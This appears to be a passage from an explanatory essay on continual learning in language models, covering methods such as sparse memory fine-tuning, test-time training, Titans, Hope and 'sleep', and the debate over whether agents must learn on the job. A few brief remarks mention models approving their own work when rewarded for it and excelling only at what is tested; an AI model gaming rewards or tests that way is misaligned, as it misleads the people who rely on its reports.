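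Larger models benefit more from self-distillation, because the teacher relies on in-context learning, which is stronger in larger models. On chemistry, self-distillation scored lower than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. This is one of the few signs that any of these methods improves with scale.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. The student sometimes picks up the teacher's habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when it has no text. The method also struggled to make large changes in behaviour, such as turning a model that answers immediately into one that reasons first. Every training question came with a good demonstration, whereas a model used in an office would get a mixture of good corrections, bad corrections and no feedback. Shenfeld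 and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations and ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Updating a few memory slots

Both methods above can change every weight in the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead trained only a few weights rarely used for other knowledge. Their model, built at Meta, has 1.3 billion weights in its standard form. They replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, and the value is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer searches the memory four times, each time finding the 32 slots whose keys best match the input, and combines their values.

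Training all the slots that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, since some of them help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot i a score:

score(i) = c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) × log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

The first factor is slot i's share of all the lookups in the current batch. B is the number of batches of ordinary web text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b(i) is how many of them used slot i. A slot that takes 5% of the lookups but is used in every comparison batch scores zero, while one that takes 1% and is used in only nine scores about 0.046. Training then changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 0.05% of the memory.

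To test this, the team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. The LoRA result shows that training only a small adapter can still cause substantial forgetting, since the adapter affects how the model processes every token while it is switched on.

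In a second experiment, the model was trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence. The best versions of all three methods learned the same amount, and the sparse method again forgot much less.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. When the team tried the other methods with plain gradient descent, those methods forgot less but also learned less, and the full fine-tuning run that learned most still lost nearly all of its NaturalQuestions score.

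A developer would ordinarily have to build the memory in before pretraining. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added it to a finished model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, by replacing parts of three layers. This damaged the model, so they first had to retrain the new parts on general conversations. With the sparse method, the model then learned new facts quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics. But the fully fine-tuned model also learned little of the new material in the time allowed, so the experiment doesn't compare forgetting at equal levels of learning. Their alternative rule for choosing memory slots improved results on one set of facts and slightly worsened them on another.

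All these experiments involve facts, which, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a company could more easily put in a searchable file. They hope an agent could get better at programming in the same way, where it is less clear what it would retrieve, but they haven't tested that. Some of their trivia facts needed only 25 slots, and a skill may draw on far more.

### Updating the weights while reading

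Test-time training updates a model on the text it is currently working with. In the version called TTT-E2E, which researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and elsewhere describe in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model reads a long document in order and keeps predicting what comes next. It compares each prediction with the actual text and takes a gradient step:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

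Here ℓₜ is the prediction loss on the t-th piece of text. After many steps, the weights W contain a compressed version of the text processed so far, so the model doesn't need to store a key and a value for every earlier token.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model for this. TTT-E2E therefore trains the starting weights W₀ to minimise

Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

which is the loss the model will have as it learns along the way. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Each Wₜ₋₁ depends on W₀ through all the earlier gradient steps, so the training program has to calculate gradients of gradients.

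The researchers tested models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. With 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* puts the speedup at 35 times for 2 million tokens, because TTT-E2E's work per token stays constant as the context grows. Training was 3.4 times slower than normal on short texts, partly because standard software doesn't support gradients of gradients.

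Test-time training compresses text into a model's weights and loses detail, so a freight assistant would still need to look up container numbers. NVIDIA compares test-time training to the brain and retrieval to a notepad, which remains useful for things like a long shopping list. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing which passages to train on is also a key part of making the method work. In that paper, a model with 4 billion weights first picks out the relevant passages, then trains only on those.

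These results mainly concern long documents. A lower loss at token 128,000 shows that the weights can store some of the information a context window would otherwise hold, but it doesn't show that a model can keep updating this way through months of different work without losing its other skills.

Titans, an earlier design that Google researchers published in December 2024, limits the risk by putting the changes in a separate memory network. The main model stays frozen during use and applies attention to one segment of text at a time. For each input, it produces a key k and a value v, and the memory network M learns to return v when given k:

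S ← βS − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²
M ← (1 − α)M + S

If M already returns the right value, the gradient is close to zero and M barely changes. A surprising input produces a large gradient and a large update. S carries part of each update forward to the next step, and α makes old memories fade. During training, the model learns how to set these quantities for each input. One version of Titans queries M before reading a new segment and places the results in front of the segment's text.

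According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), the largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. After fine-tuning for BABILong, a test of combining facts scattered through a very long text, Titans scored above 90% on texts a million tokens long. The essay points out that each user would need a separate copy of M, which brings back the cost of serving private weights.

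### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* (2025), by the same team as *Titans*, treats a model as a set of learning processes running at different speeds. In an ordinary language model, attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change after release. The paper's model, Hope, adds parts that update at speeds between these two extremes.

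Hope replaces each frozen feedforward layer with a chain of blocks. A block with chunk length C keeps its weights fixed for C tokens, adds up the gradients over that stretch, and then takes one step:

θ ← θ − Σₜ ηₜ∇L(θ; xₜ)

One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it learned, while the slow block bases each update on all 10,000 tokens since its last one. This resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and neocortex that McClelland and colleagues proposed, but with more than two levels.

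The team trained versions of Hope with up to 1.3 billion weights from scratch. They also converted an existing 8-billion-weight Llama model by replacing its feedforward layers and training it on another 15 billion tokens. In the test most relevant to forgetting, the converted model had to learn two languages it had barely seen, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context. When the ordinary model received both languages in sequence, it lost most of what it had gained from them. Each added memory level reduced this forgetting, and with three levels the model did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation on tests that added new categories of text over time. But standard attention beat the version of Hope without attention on short-context recall and on finding a single fact in a long text.

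Bing Liu, co-author of *Lifelong Machine Learning*, told Transformer that the idea already existed and that "they're probably just making the model forget a little bit less". This is a fair reading of the language test, which covers only two languages and doesn't show what would happen after twenty. The developers don't claim to have eliminated forgetting. *Nested Learning* describes it as a natural result of compression into limited capacity, which agrees with what Marek and colleagues found in small language models. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, told an investor that the work might be enough for continual learning but he doubted it.

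Liu also warned that with several learning systems running at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. The roboticist Chris Paxton objected to the models' small size, saying that Hope seemed far from useful beyond toy tasks. He was comparing models of 760 million to 1.3 billion weights with Gemini 3 Pro, which may have about a trillion. The converted Llama model is larger, but by that estimate it is still less than a hundredth the size of Gemini 3 Pro.

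### Self-editing and sleep

In Hope, a slow block can still lose old knowledge when its turn to update comes. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add periods in which the model takes in no new material and moves recent learning into slower weights. Each block now consists of several smaller networks called experts. When a fast block is due to update, the program goes through three steps:

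1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small new expert to the next slower block. It then trains only this expert, so that the model with the new weights behaves like the model before the update. The training text comes from the old version of the model and from the new one's own attempts.
3. It applies the fast block's update, clears the experts that earlier sleep periods had added to that block, and switches on the new expert.

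This is distillation, but into a network with more capacity than the original. The existing slow weights stay frozen during the transfer, so the new material can't overwrite them, as in progressive networks. The drawback is also similar, since the slowest block can't pass its contents to a slower one and could eventually fill up. Developers can include the spare experts from the start and leave them switched off until needed.

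In the next stage, "dreaming", the model writes its own practice material. This builds on SEAL, a method introduced by Zweiger and colleagues in 2025. A SEAL model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", such as restatements of the passage and conclusions that follow from it. SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, tests the copies, and rewards the model for the self-edits that raised the score. Over time the model gets better at writing useful training text. But a model that keeps editing itself can forget earlier material. Behrouz and colleagues cite this as a reason to transfer memories before dreaming begins.

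The method changes SEAL in two ways. First, while dreaming, the model also routes its computation through randomly chosen experts to bring in unrelated knowledge. Second, the program then keeps mainly the texts that would change the weights most. The table shows how well models answered questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages together |
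|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without self-written text | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four memory speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the practice text. For a single passage, the full method scores 17 points higher than no training, and removing dreaming eliminates 13.2 of those points. The scores cover only the new passages, so they don't measure what the model lost elsewhere.

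The evidence on forgetting comes from other tests. In a repeat of the Manchu and Kalamang experiment, the model nearly recovered its single-language scores after three stages of transfer. With supervised fine-tuning, it forgot at least one of the languages and did worse on it than with plain in-context learning. On BABILong, Hope with sleep remained accurate up to 10 million tokens, well past where Titans failed, but only after fine-tuning for that test.

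The new experts mattered less in mathematics. Sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score on a 2024 competition from 73.8 to 79.2, and to 78.2 without the new experts. On visual puzzles, the success rate was 80% with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but this is weak evidence because there were only eight test puzzles, preselected as solvable. Each training step of sleep takes about four times as much computation as a step of supervised fine-tuning, although fine-tuning needed more time overall to reach the same mathematics scores.

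Behrouz and colleagues also cite a risk of self-distillation found by Kim and colleagues (2026). A teacher model with too much information can train a student model to stop expressing uncertainty while it reasons. The student improves quickly on familiar mathematics, but its performance on unfamiliar problems can fall by up to 40%. The two-stage design is meant to reduce this kind of damage, but the tests above didn't cover months of repeated sleep.

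### How close these methods are to use

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* uses "overhang" to mean an ability that could arrive quickly because most of its parts already exist. The essay describes language models as already having two very large memories, one in their weights and one in their context, and lacking only a connection between them. Titans and Hope provide that connection at small scale. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible addition to future Gemini models. The essay concludes that the path to AGI may be shorter than people expect if such methods scale and no other major obstacle appears.

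The essay suggests starting with updates that many people can share, such as one that teaches a model the week's news. Private versions for large companies might come next. A business that pays a senior engineer over $200,000 a year might pay a great deal for a model that had learned its code, documents and internal messages. The essay acknowledges that such models would be difficult to serve, especially with Hope, because nearly all of its weights can change during a session.

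There is little evidence that these methods will scale. Self-distillation improved as models grew from 3 to 14 billion weights, but most of the other experiments used only one or two model sizes. Liu, who wants agents to gather their own training data, also objects that people still prepare it for them. The table shows how much the researchers supplied.

| Method | Largest model tested | What the model learned from |
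|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, in *RL's Razor* | 3 billion weights (7 billion for a robot) | Questions with automatically checkable answers |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Questions with an expert demonstration for each |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | One fact or passage at a time, with paraphrases |
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion | The document it was reading |
| Titans | 760 million | The text it was reading |
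| Hope and sleep | 8 billion | Labelled examples, language materials, chosen passages |

None of these experiments used a model comparable in size to the leading commercial systems. Of the methods in the table, only reinforcement learning is in wide commercial use, and developers mostly apply it before release. Cursor's updates to its coding agent come closest to continual learning after release, but the published results measure how users responded, not which abilities the model lost. In October 2026, almost two years after Titans, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as largely static once deployed.

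## The dispute over whether useful agents must learn on the job

How much will frozen weights limit what models can do at work? In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an answer that people were still debating at the end of 2026. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models for his podcast. They tidied transcripts, picked clips to post online and helped to write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. The bigger problem, he thought, was that they never got better at it, as his human editors had. His argument has four steps:

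1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models can't do this. A user can't give one some general feedback and expect it to be better next month.
3. Better prompts, summaries of past sessions and extra training don't make up for it.
4. So most white-collar jobs will stay out of reach until models can learn on the job, even if developers collect much more data about the work.

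Patel is arguing for a limit on how useful AI can be, but the argument doesn't depend on forgetting. A network that never forgot anything would still have the weakness Patel describes if nobody trained it after release.

Patel disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher. Bricken had said on the podcast that white-collar work should be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because the work was so valuable and data on it so easy to collect. Patel thought that if progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

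### What makes a worker valuable

Patel's editors improved by noticing small things about the audience and his tastes, without anyone building a training programme for each part of their work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gave another example. A biologist at a dinner said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model could easily learn it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel argued that building a separate training pipeline for every such task would cost more than it saved.

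Suppose a thousand companies all use the same 100 programs, and each also has 100 small routines of its own. Developers can cover the shared programs with 100 training projects that serve every company, but covering the private routines would take 100,000 projects that each serve only one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Patel's essay that learning on the job is very useful, but thought that other weaknesses usually stop models first. In mid-2025, agents couldn't match what a human software engineer did in three hours. Greenblatt thought this was because they were bad at acting as agents, or just confused. A person can't gain months of experience in three hours either, so a lack of on-the-job learning was probably not the main cause.

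Comparing a model with both a newcomer and an experienced employee could separate the two explanations. If the freight company's assistant does worse than a temp on their first morning, it lacks something other than experience. If it matches the temp but falls well short of a clerk with six months' experience there, Patel is probably right about what is missing. His score of five out of ten doesn't distinguish these cases.

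In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the comparison with people. He thinks AI no longer needs to imitate human intelligence, much as aircraft engineers stopped trying to build a bird, and that companies may want systems that assist people more than systems that replace them. Assisting people is a reasonable goal for a product, but it doesn't rebut Patel's first premise, because an assistant to the macrophage specialist still has to know how that laboratory prepares its slides.

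### A difference of degree or of kind

Patel accepts that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few suggestions were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. Its next suggestions could then be good, but by the end of the session it had lost everything it had learned.

Greenblatt thinks the gap between this and human learning is one of degree. He says people learn at work mostly by seeing for themselves, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly and then adjusting, which resembles an update in reinforcement learning. A model could learn the same way, but current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, particularly when training rewards them for approving it. They also learn less from each example. Greenblatt expected both to improve, and thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement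 learning would already be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks if somebody made it easy to use.

Even a difference of degree can rule something out in practice. If the finance director makes twenty corrections to each monthly cost report, the freight assistant gets at most 240 corrections in a year. A clerk may need to hear each one only once. Cursor's live training uses billions of tokens from users for each small improvement in its coding agent. A method that needs that much data will not teach a model what one office prefers, though in principle the clerk's learning and Cursor's training are the same thing.

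Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers the gap more serious. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Transformer reports that he agreed with Patel about continual learning. Part of the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, covers his company's plan for a model that learns from deployment.

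Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, held a position in between. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were "tractable" but "still difficult". Transformer reported that he put continual learning "three or four or five" major papers away.

Richard Sutton, who also worked on loss of plasticity, doubts the whole language-model approach. Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) summarises his objection that deployed language models use huge amounts of computing without learning from it. Sutton also objects that their training depends on human data, which developers can't expand at will, and teaches them more about what a person would say next than about how the world works. Patel agrees that these gaps are real but doesn't accept that they doom language models. He sees imitation and reinforcement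 learning as points on a continuum, and pretrained models as a useful starting point, much as fossil fuels were a necessary stage for industry.

By October 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents the pair's "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations always need updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That method was built to prevent a different problem, loss of plasticity, so his claim is a strong one.

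The big world hypothesis is a good reason to want agents that keep updating, but it doesn't require the updates to be in the network's weights. An agent that revises its notes every evening is also correcting its approximation of the world.

### Can written notes replace practice?

Patel's best-known example, which concerns the third premise, is a saxophone teacher who gives each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel thinks no child would learn this way, however good the instructions became, yet people have to teach language models like this.

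He gave a more ordinary example from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change. Patel expected such summaries to be even more brittle outside software, where less of the work is text.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment, where the agent would see it before changing anything, though he wasn't sure that this worked yet. He also pointed out that models differ from the saxophone students, because a user can start the same model in the same state as many times as they like, with hundreds of thousands of words of instructions and any tools they build. He was confident that with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

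A program like that is a written memory that can be run, so nobody has to learn to play by reading it. Much of what the freight assistant needs could also be stored as programs. For example, the assistant could fill in customs declarations by running a tested script that contains the whole procedure. A podcast host's sense of which joke to keep is much harder to write as a script.

The saxophone example is also a harder case than most office work because every student is a beginner. Notes on fingering would help a professional clarinettist a lot, and a pretrained model is often in a similar position because it has already seen thousands of cost reports from other companies. Patel's argument is most convincing for skills unlike anything in the training data.

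Lambert called continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". An estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro put everything published on Interconnects at only about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into existing context windows, but Lambert had never tried giving it all to a model. He also didn't know of anyone who had recorded all the relevant context of their job in a form a model could easily read. He expected memory features and connections to people's other software to supply this context, and better reasoning models to make more use of it. He thought the result would be indistinguishable from continual learning.

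Lambert also noted that context windows were growing steadily, but that growth has mostly stopped. Retrieval makes his argument less dependent on longer windows, though someone still has to keep the records it draws on.

Patel himself considered a version of this idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2026. He wrote that employers often say new staff aren't productive for the first six months, and asked what would happen if those six months fitted into the context window. Nobody would then need to move the experience into the weights. At 40,000 tokens a day, the freight assistant would produce about 7.3 million tokens in six months, roughly seven times the largest windows the leading companies list.

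Patel did not stay persuaded, at least about notes. In August, he returned to the saxophone example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, this time with students who write the notes themselves. He argued that even an infinite line of students could not produce a text that let the next beginner play well at the first attempt. He thinks AI systems can't do whole jobs as well as people while text files are their only way to carry experience between sessions.

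### Amodei's example of coding

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Patel the most direct reply in February 2026. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said that existing methods "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning large numbers of AI systems as capable as the best human experts. Pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model a very wide range of skills before anyone uses it, and the model keeps those skills. In-context learning then adapts it to the task. Amodei described this adaptation as a little weaker and shorter-lived than a person's learning on the job, but said a person would still need days or weeks to read a million tokens of context. He was unsure whether training and in-context learning together would be enough for everything, but was confident that they could bring in trillions of dollars.

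He cited programming as evidence. Some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code themselves, and Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company is not one of users' main complaints.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because a codebase is already a memory outside the programmer's head. Few other jobs have anything like it, and he thought this was why AI had advanced so quickly in coding. Amodei answered that if reading the codebase gives the model everything a new engineer spends six months learning, then a context window can replace those six months.

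Both could be right. Coding is good evidence that a frozen model can do a job without a long period of learning on the job when the work leaves a full written record. It doesn't show whether the same is true when the record is thin, as it is for a podcast editor. The remaining disagreement is over how many jobs leave such a record, or could if employers decided to keep one.

Amodei expects a capable model to assemble much of the record itself. Asked about Patel's video editors, he said the model would use a computer to watch earlier interviews, read what people said about them, study past edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Patel objected that better computer use wouldn't be enough, because he still hired people for text-only jobs. He said a model might now rate seven out of ten at picking clips, but he had no ongoing way to help it improve.

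Patel also distrusted what programmers say about their own productivity. In one study, experienced developers working on code they knew well felt faster with AI tools, but by his account they were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to deceive itself about this. Nobody outside the company could check his answer. Even if he was right, a tool can make people much more productive without being able to do the job alone.

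A sponsor's message that accompanied one of Patel's later episodes, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), describes an arrangement close to the one Lambert had predicted. Patel's team uses an AI agent, Grok Bot, that reads interview transcripts, consults a file of his preferences, suggests edits and picks clips for him to review. Patel still has editors, and the message describes the agent as saving them time. Because the message is an advertisement, it is weak evidence of how well the arrangement works.

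Another reason Amodei doesn't want continual learning is safety. He told the columnist Ross Douthat, also in February 2026, that he doubted it was necessary and that doing without it might be one way to make AI systems safe. He said an agent with fixed weights is like the same person in every conversation.

### Can developers train the skills in advance?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies' spending showed they were far from a human-like learner. They were paying an industry of suppliers to build environments where models practice tasks such as using web browsers or building financial models in Excel. People, by contrast, don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel reasoned that paying for these environments is a waste of money if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

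Even if a model could learn Excel at work, teaching it once would be more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel himself raised this possibility, which the dilemma leaves out. He accepted it for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

Amodei gave a different reason for the spending when Patel put the point to him two months later. He said Anthropic hopes that reinforcement learning on a broad enough range of tasks will help models generalise to skills they haven't practised, so developers don't expect to cover every skill in advance. Broader training data had this effect on earlier models. GPT-1 trained mainly on fiction and generalised poorly to other text, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices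 with plausible numbers.

If Amodei is right, the spending may be how developers get models that adapt quickly, and it doesn't show that they have given up on such models. The two explanations predict different results with unfamiliar software. A model that has only learned a long list of programs should struggle with the freight company's in-house customs program, while one that has learned how to learn programs should pick it up from a manual and a few attempts.

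### How much could change without it

Patel concluded that today's models, without continual learning, would change the economy less than some people claimed. Mowshowitz disagreed. In a line Transformer quotes, he wrote that models stuck at "essentially current levels" would still have "a transformational impact". He expected companies to rebuild their work around what models do well instead of giving up when a model can't directly replace a worker.

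Mowshowitz also noted that some employees cost more than they bring in for years, and that an American doctor needs a college degree, medical school and a residency. A hundred hours spent on an AI is very little by comparison. He argued that few companies would invest years in one AI worker while each model is out of date within months, but that the investment would start to make sense if progress stalled.

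Patel and Mowshowitz may disagree more about what to call the effect than about its size. Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, but losing even a fifth would be an enormous change. Greenblatt agreed with Patel on the narrower point that mass automation of office work would need further progress in AI.

Patel and Amodei disagree about why large companies have been slow to adopt AI, so the slow adoption doesn't settle the dispute. In December 2025 Patel called it "cope" to say that new technology just takes time to spread. He quoted a post by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote that skilled immigrants fit into the economy at once and that AGI would be able to do the same. Patel added that a truly human-like AI should be even easier to bring into a company than a person, since it could read the company's messages and files in minutes. Amodei replied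 that adoption really does take time. He said a large food company has to get approval for Claude Code from its lawyers and security staff and then explain the cost to managers, while a start-up can begin using it the same day.

Each side has a case that the other's explanation doesn't fit. The start-up and the food company can buy the same model, so a missing ability can't explain why one adopts it months after the other. But Patel has no purchasing department and wants the tools to work, so slow purchasing or reluctance can't explain why he still hires people.

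### Will automated research find the answer?

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work. After six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to build this into current models, but 2032 was seven years away, and GPT-1 had come out only seven years before.

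Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied under Patel's essay that he agreed with most of it but put the same milestone at the end of 2028. He argued that once AI became better than any human programmer, AI research would speed up, and an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the same year. In *AI 2027*, developers reach the milestone gradually by adding a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work, until a more elegant method replaces these updates.

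Greenblatt also expected fully automated AI research before models could learn as efficiently as the best people, partly because of the computing available. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,300 times as many. A model that learned as much as a person from the same experience and computing could fit thousands of lifetimes of learning into one training run and would far surpass any human. Because this would follow almost at once, he reasoned that models would probably either reach human learning efficiency late or need much more computing than a brain to learn as well.

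Patel found Kokotajlo's argument "super implausible" in December 2025, because an automated researcher would have to discover an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century, while lacking learning abilities that children have. He now thought companies would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. In June he had expected a huge jump in the models' value once the problem was solved, but by December he was comparing it to in-context learning, which developers have kept improving since GPT-3. He no longer thought the first company to succeed would pull far ahead, because rivals would copy the method and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had missed.

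Eleven months later, Patel (2026) had changed his mind about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He had watched AI solve hundreds of important mathematical problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems, even though it could not ask deep new questions. AI research seemed to him even better suited to this kind of progress, because its results are easy to measure and most past advances needed little new theory.

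Later the same month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel said that models are still less productive because of the learning abilities they lack. GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, he said, "but it can't be my video editor". The only part of his original argument he had dropped was the assumption that an AI needs those abilities before it can help to invent them.

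Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replied with several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second is close to sample efficiency, which Greenblatt considers one of the main gaps, so automated researchers would at least have a relevant target. But games provide a score, and a method that learns them quickly might still do badly with feedback such as a podcast host's comment that an edit feels slow.

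Other researchers were more cautious. In September 2026 Patel asked three of them for the likeliest technical reason why superintelligence might not have changed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models might keep excelling at whatever people test without generalising beyond it, and that continual learning might be extremely hard, though Millidge thought this outcome unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed, and also mentioned poor judgment and models' inability to check their own work well enough. Schulman said that users often greet a new model as AGI, but that it starts to feel dumb after about a month. That fits Patel's complaint about tools that never improve, but it would also happen if people took a month to find a model's faults.

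In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. This would make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Lambert never thought the kind of continual learning Patel wants required such a difference.

### Dated predictions

These forecasts differ in what they predict. Patel's is about an AI that works as well as a person with six months in the job, while Lambert's is about a system that feels as if it adapts quickly, whether or not its weights change. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted, according to Transformer, that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but people could easily disagree about what counts as satisfying.

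A technical solution might also not reach everyone at once. A rough estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast site is that a server needs over 2,400 simultaneous requests to run one copy of DeepSeek V3 efficiently. If learning on the job requires a full private set of weights, a large company could send enough requests to run its copy efficiently, but one person working alone might pay for a hundred times as much computing per answer. The freight company could then still be using notes or a small adapter years after researchers had declared the problem solved.

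By November 2026 several of the same people were forecasting superintelligence, which would presumably be able to learn on the job. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a somewhat less than 50% chance that an AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027.

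| Made | By | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds that AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 2028 |
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of the same kind of learning | End of 2028 |
| 2025 | Lambert, in Interconnects | Better management of a user's context | 2026 |
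| 2025 | Lambert, in Interconnects | In-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation | 2027 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | AGI is still a decade away | About 2035 |
| December 2025 | Patel | Companies release something they call continual learning | 2026 |
| December 2025 | Patel | Significant progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but not all knowledge work automated | 2030 |
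| December 2025 | Patel | Human-level continual learning, after another 5 to 10 years of progress | About 2031 to 2036 |
| By January 2026 | Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| February 2026 | Amodei | A "good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two | 2027 to early 2028 |
| February 2026 | Amodei | About even odds, within one to three years, of an AI video editor as good as a person after six months | 2027 to early 2029 |
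| November 2026 | Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | 2030, possibly 2027 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation (median estimate) | 2040 |

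## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

Forecasts about learning on the job are hard to settle with ordinary benchmarks. Most benchmarks pose questions separately and clear what the model has seen after each one, so a strong model can score well without learning anything. Putting the questions into one long session doesn't solve the problem, since scores may rise only because the later questions are easier.

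### Reward with and without a history

*Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026, measures gain by running each system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its history and once starting afresh on every task. For task t, the gain is

gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(without history)

A hard task lowers the reward in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare different kinds of work, the benchmark divides the average gain by the room for improvement that the system had without its history:

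normalised gain = (r̄_with − r̄_without) / (r_max − r̄_without)

Here r̄ is the average reward over the series and r_max is the highest average the task allows. The measure works only if the tasks share something that no model could know from pretraining.

In one of the six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews. The database's tables and columns have abbreviated names, and its prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − q/15, where q is the number of queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers where the prices are can answer later questions with fewer queries.

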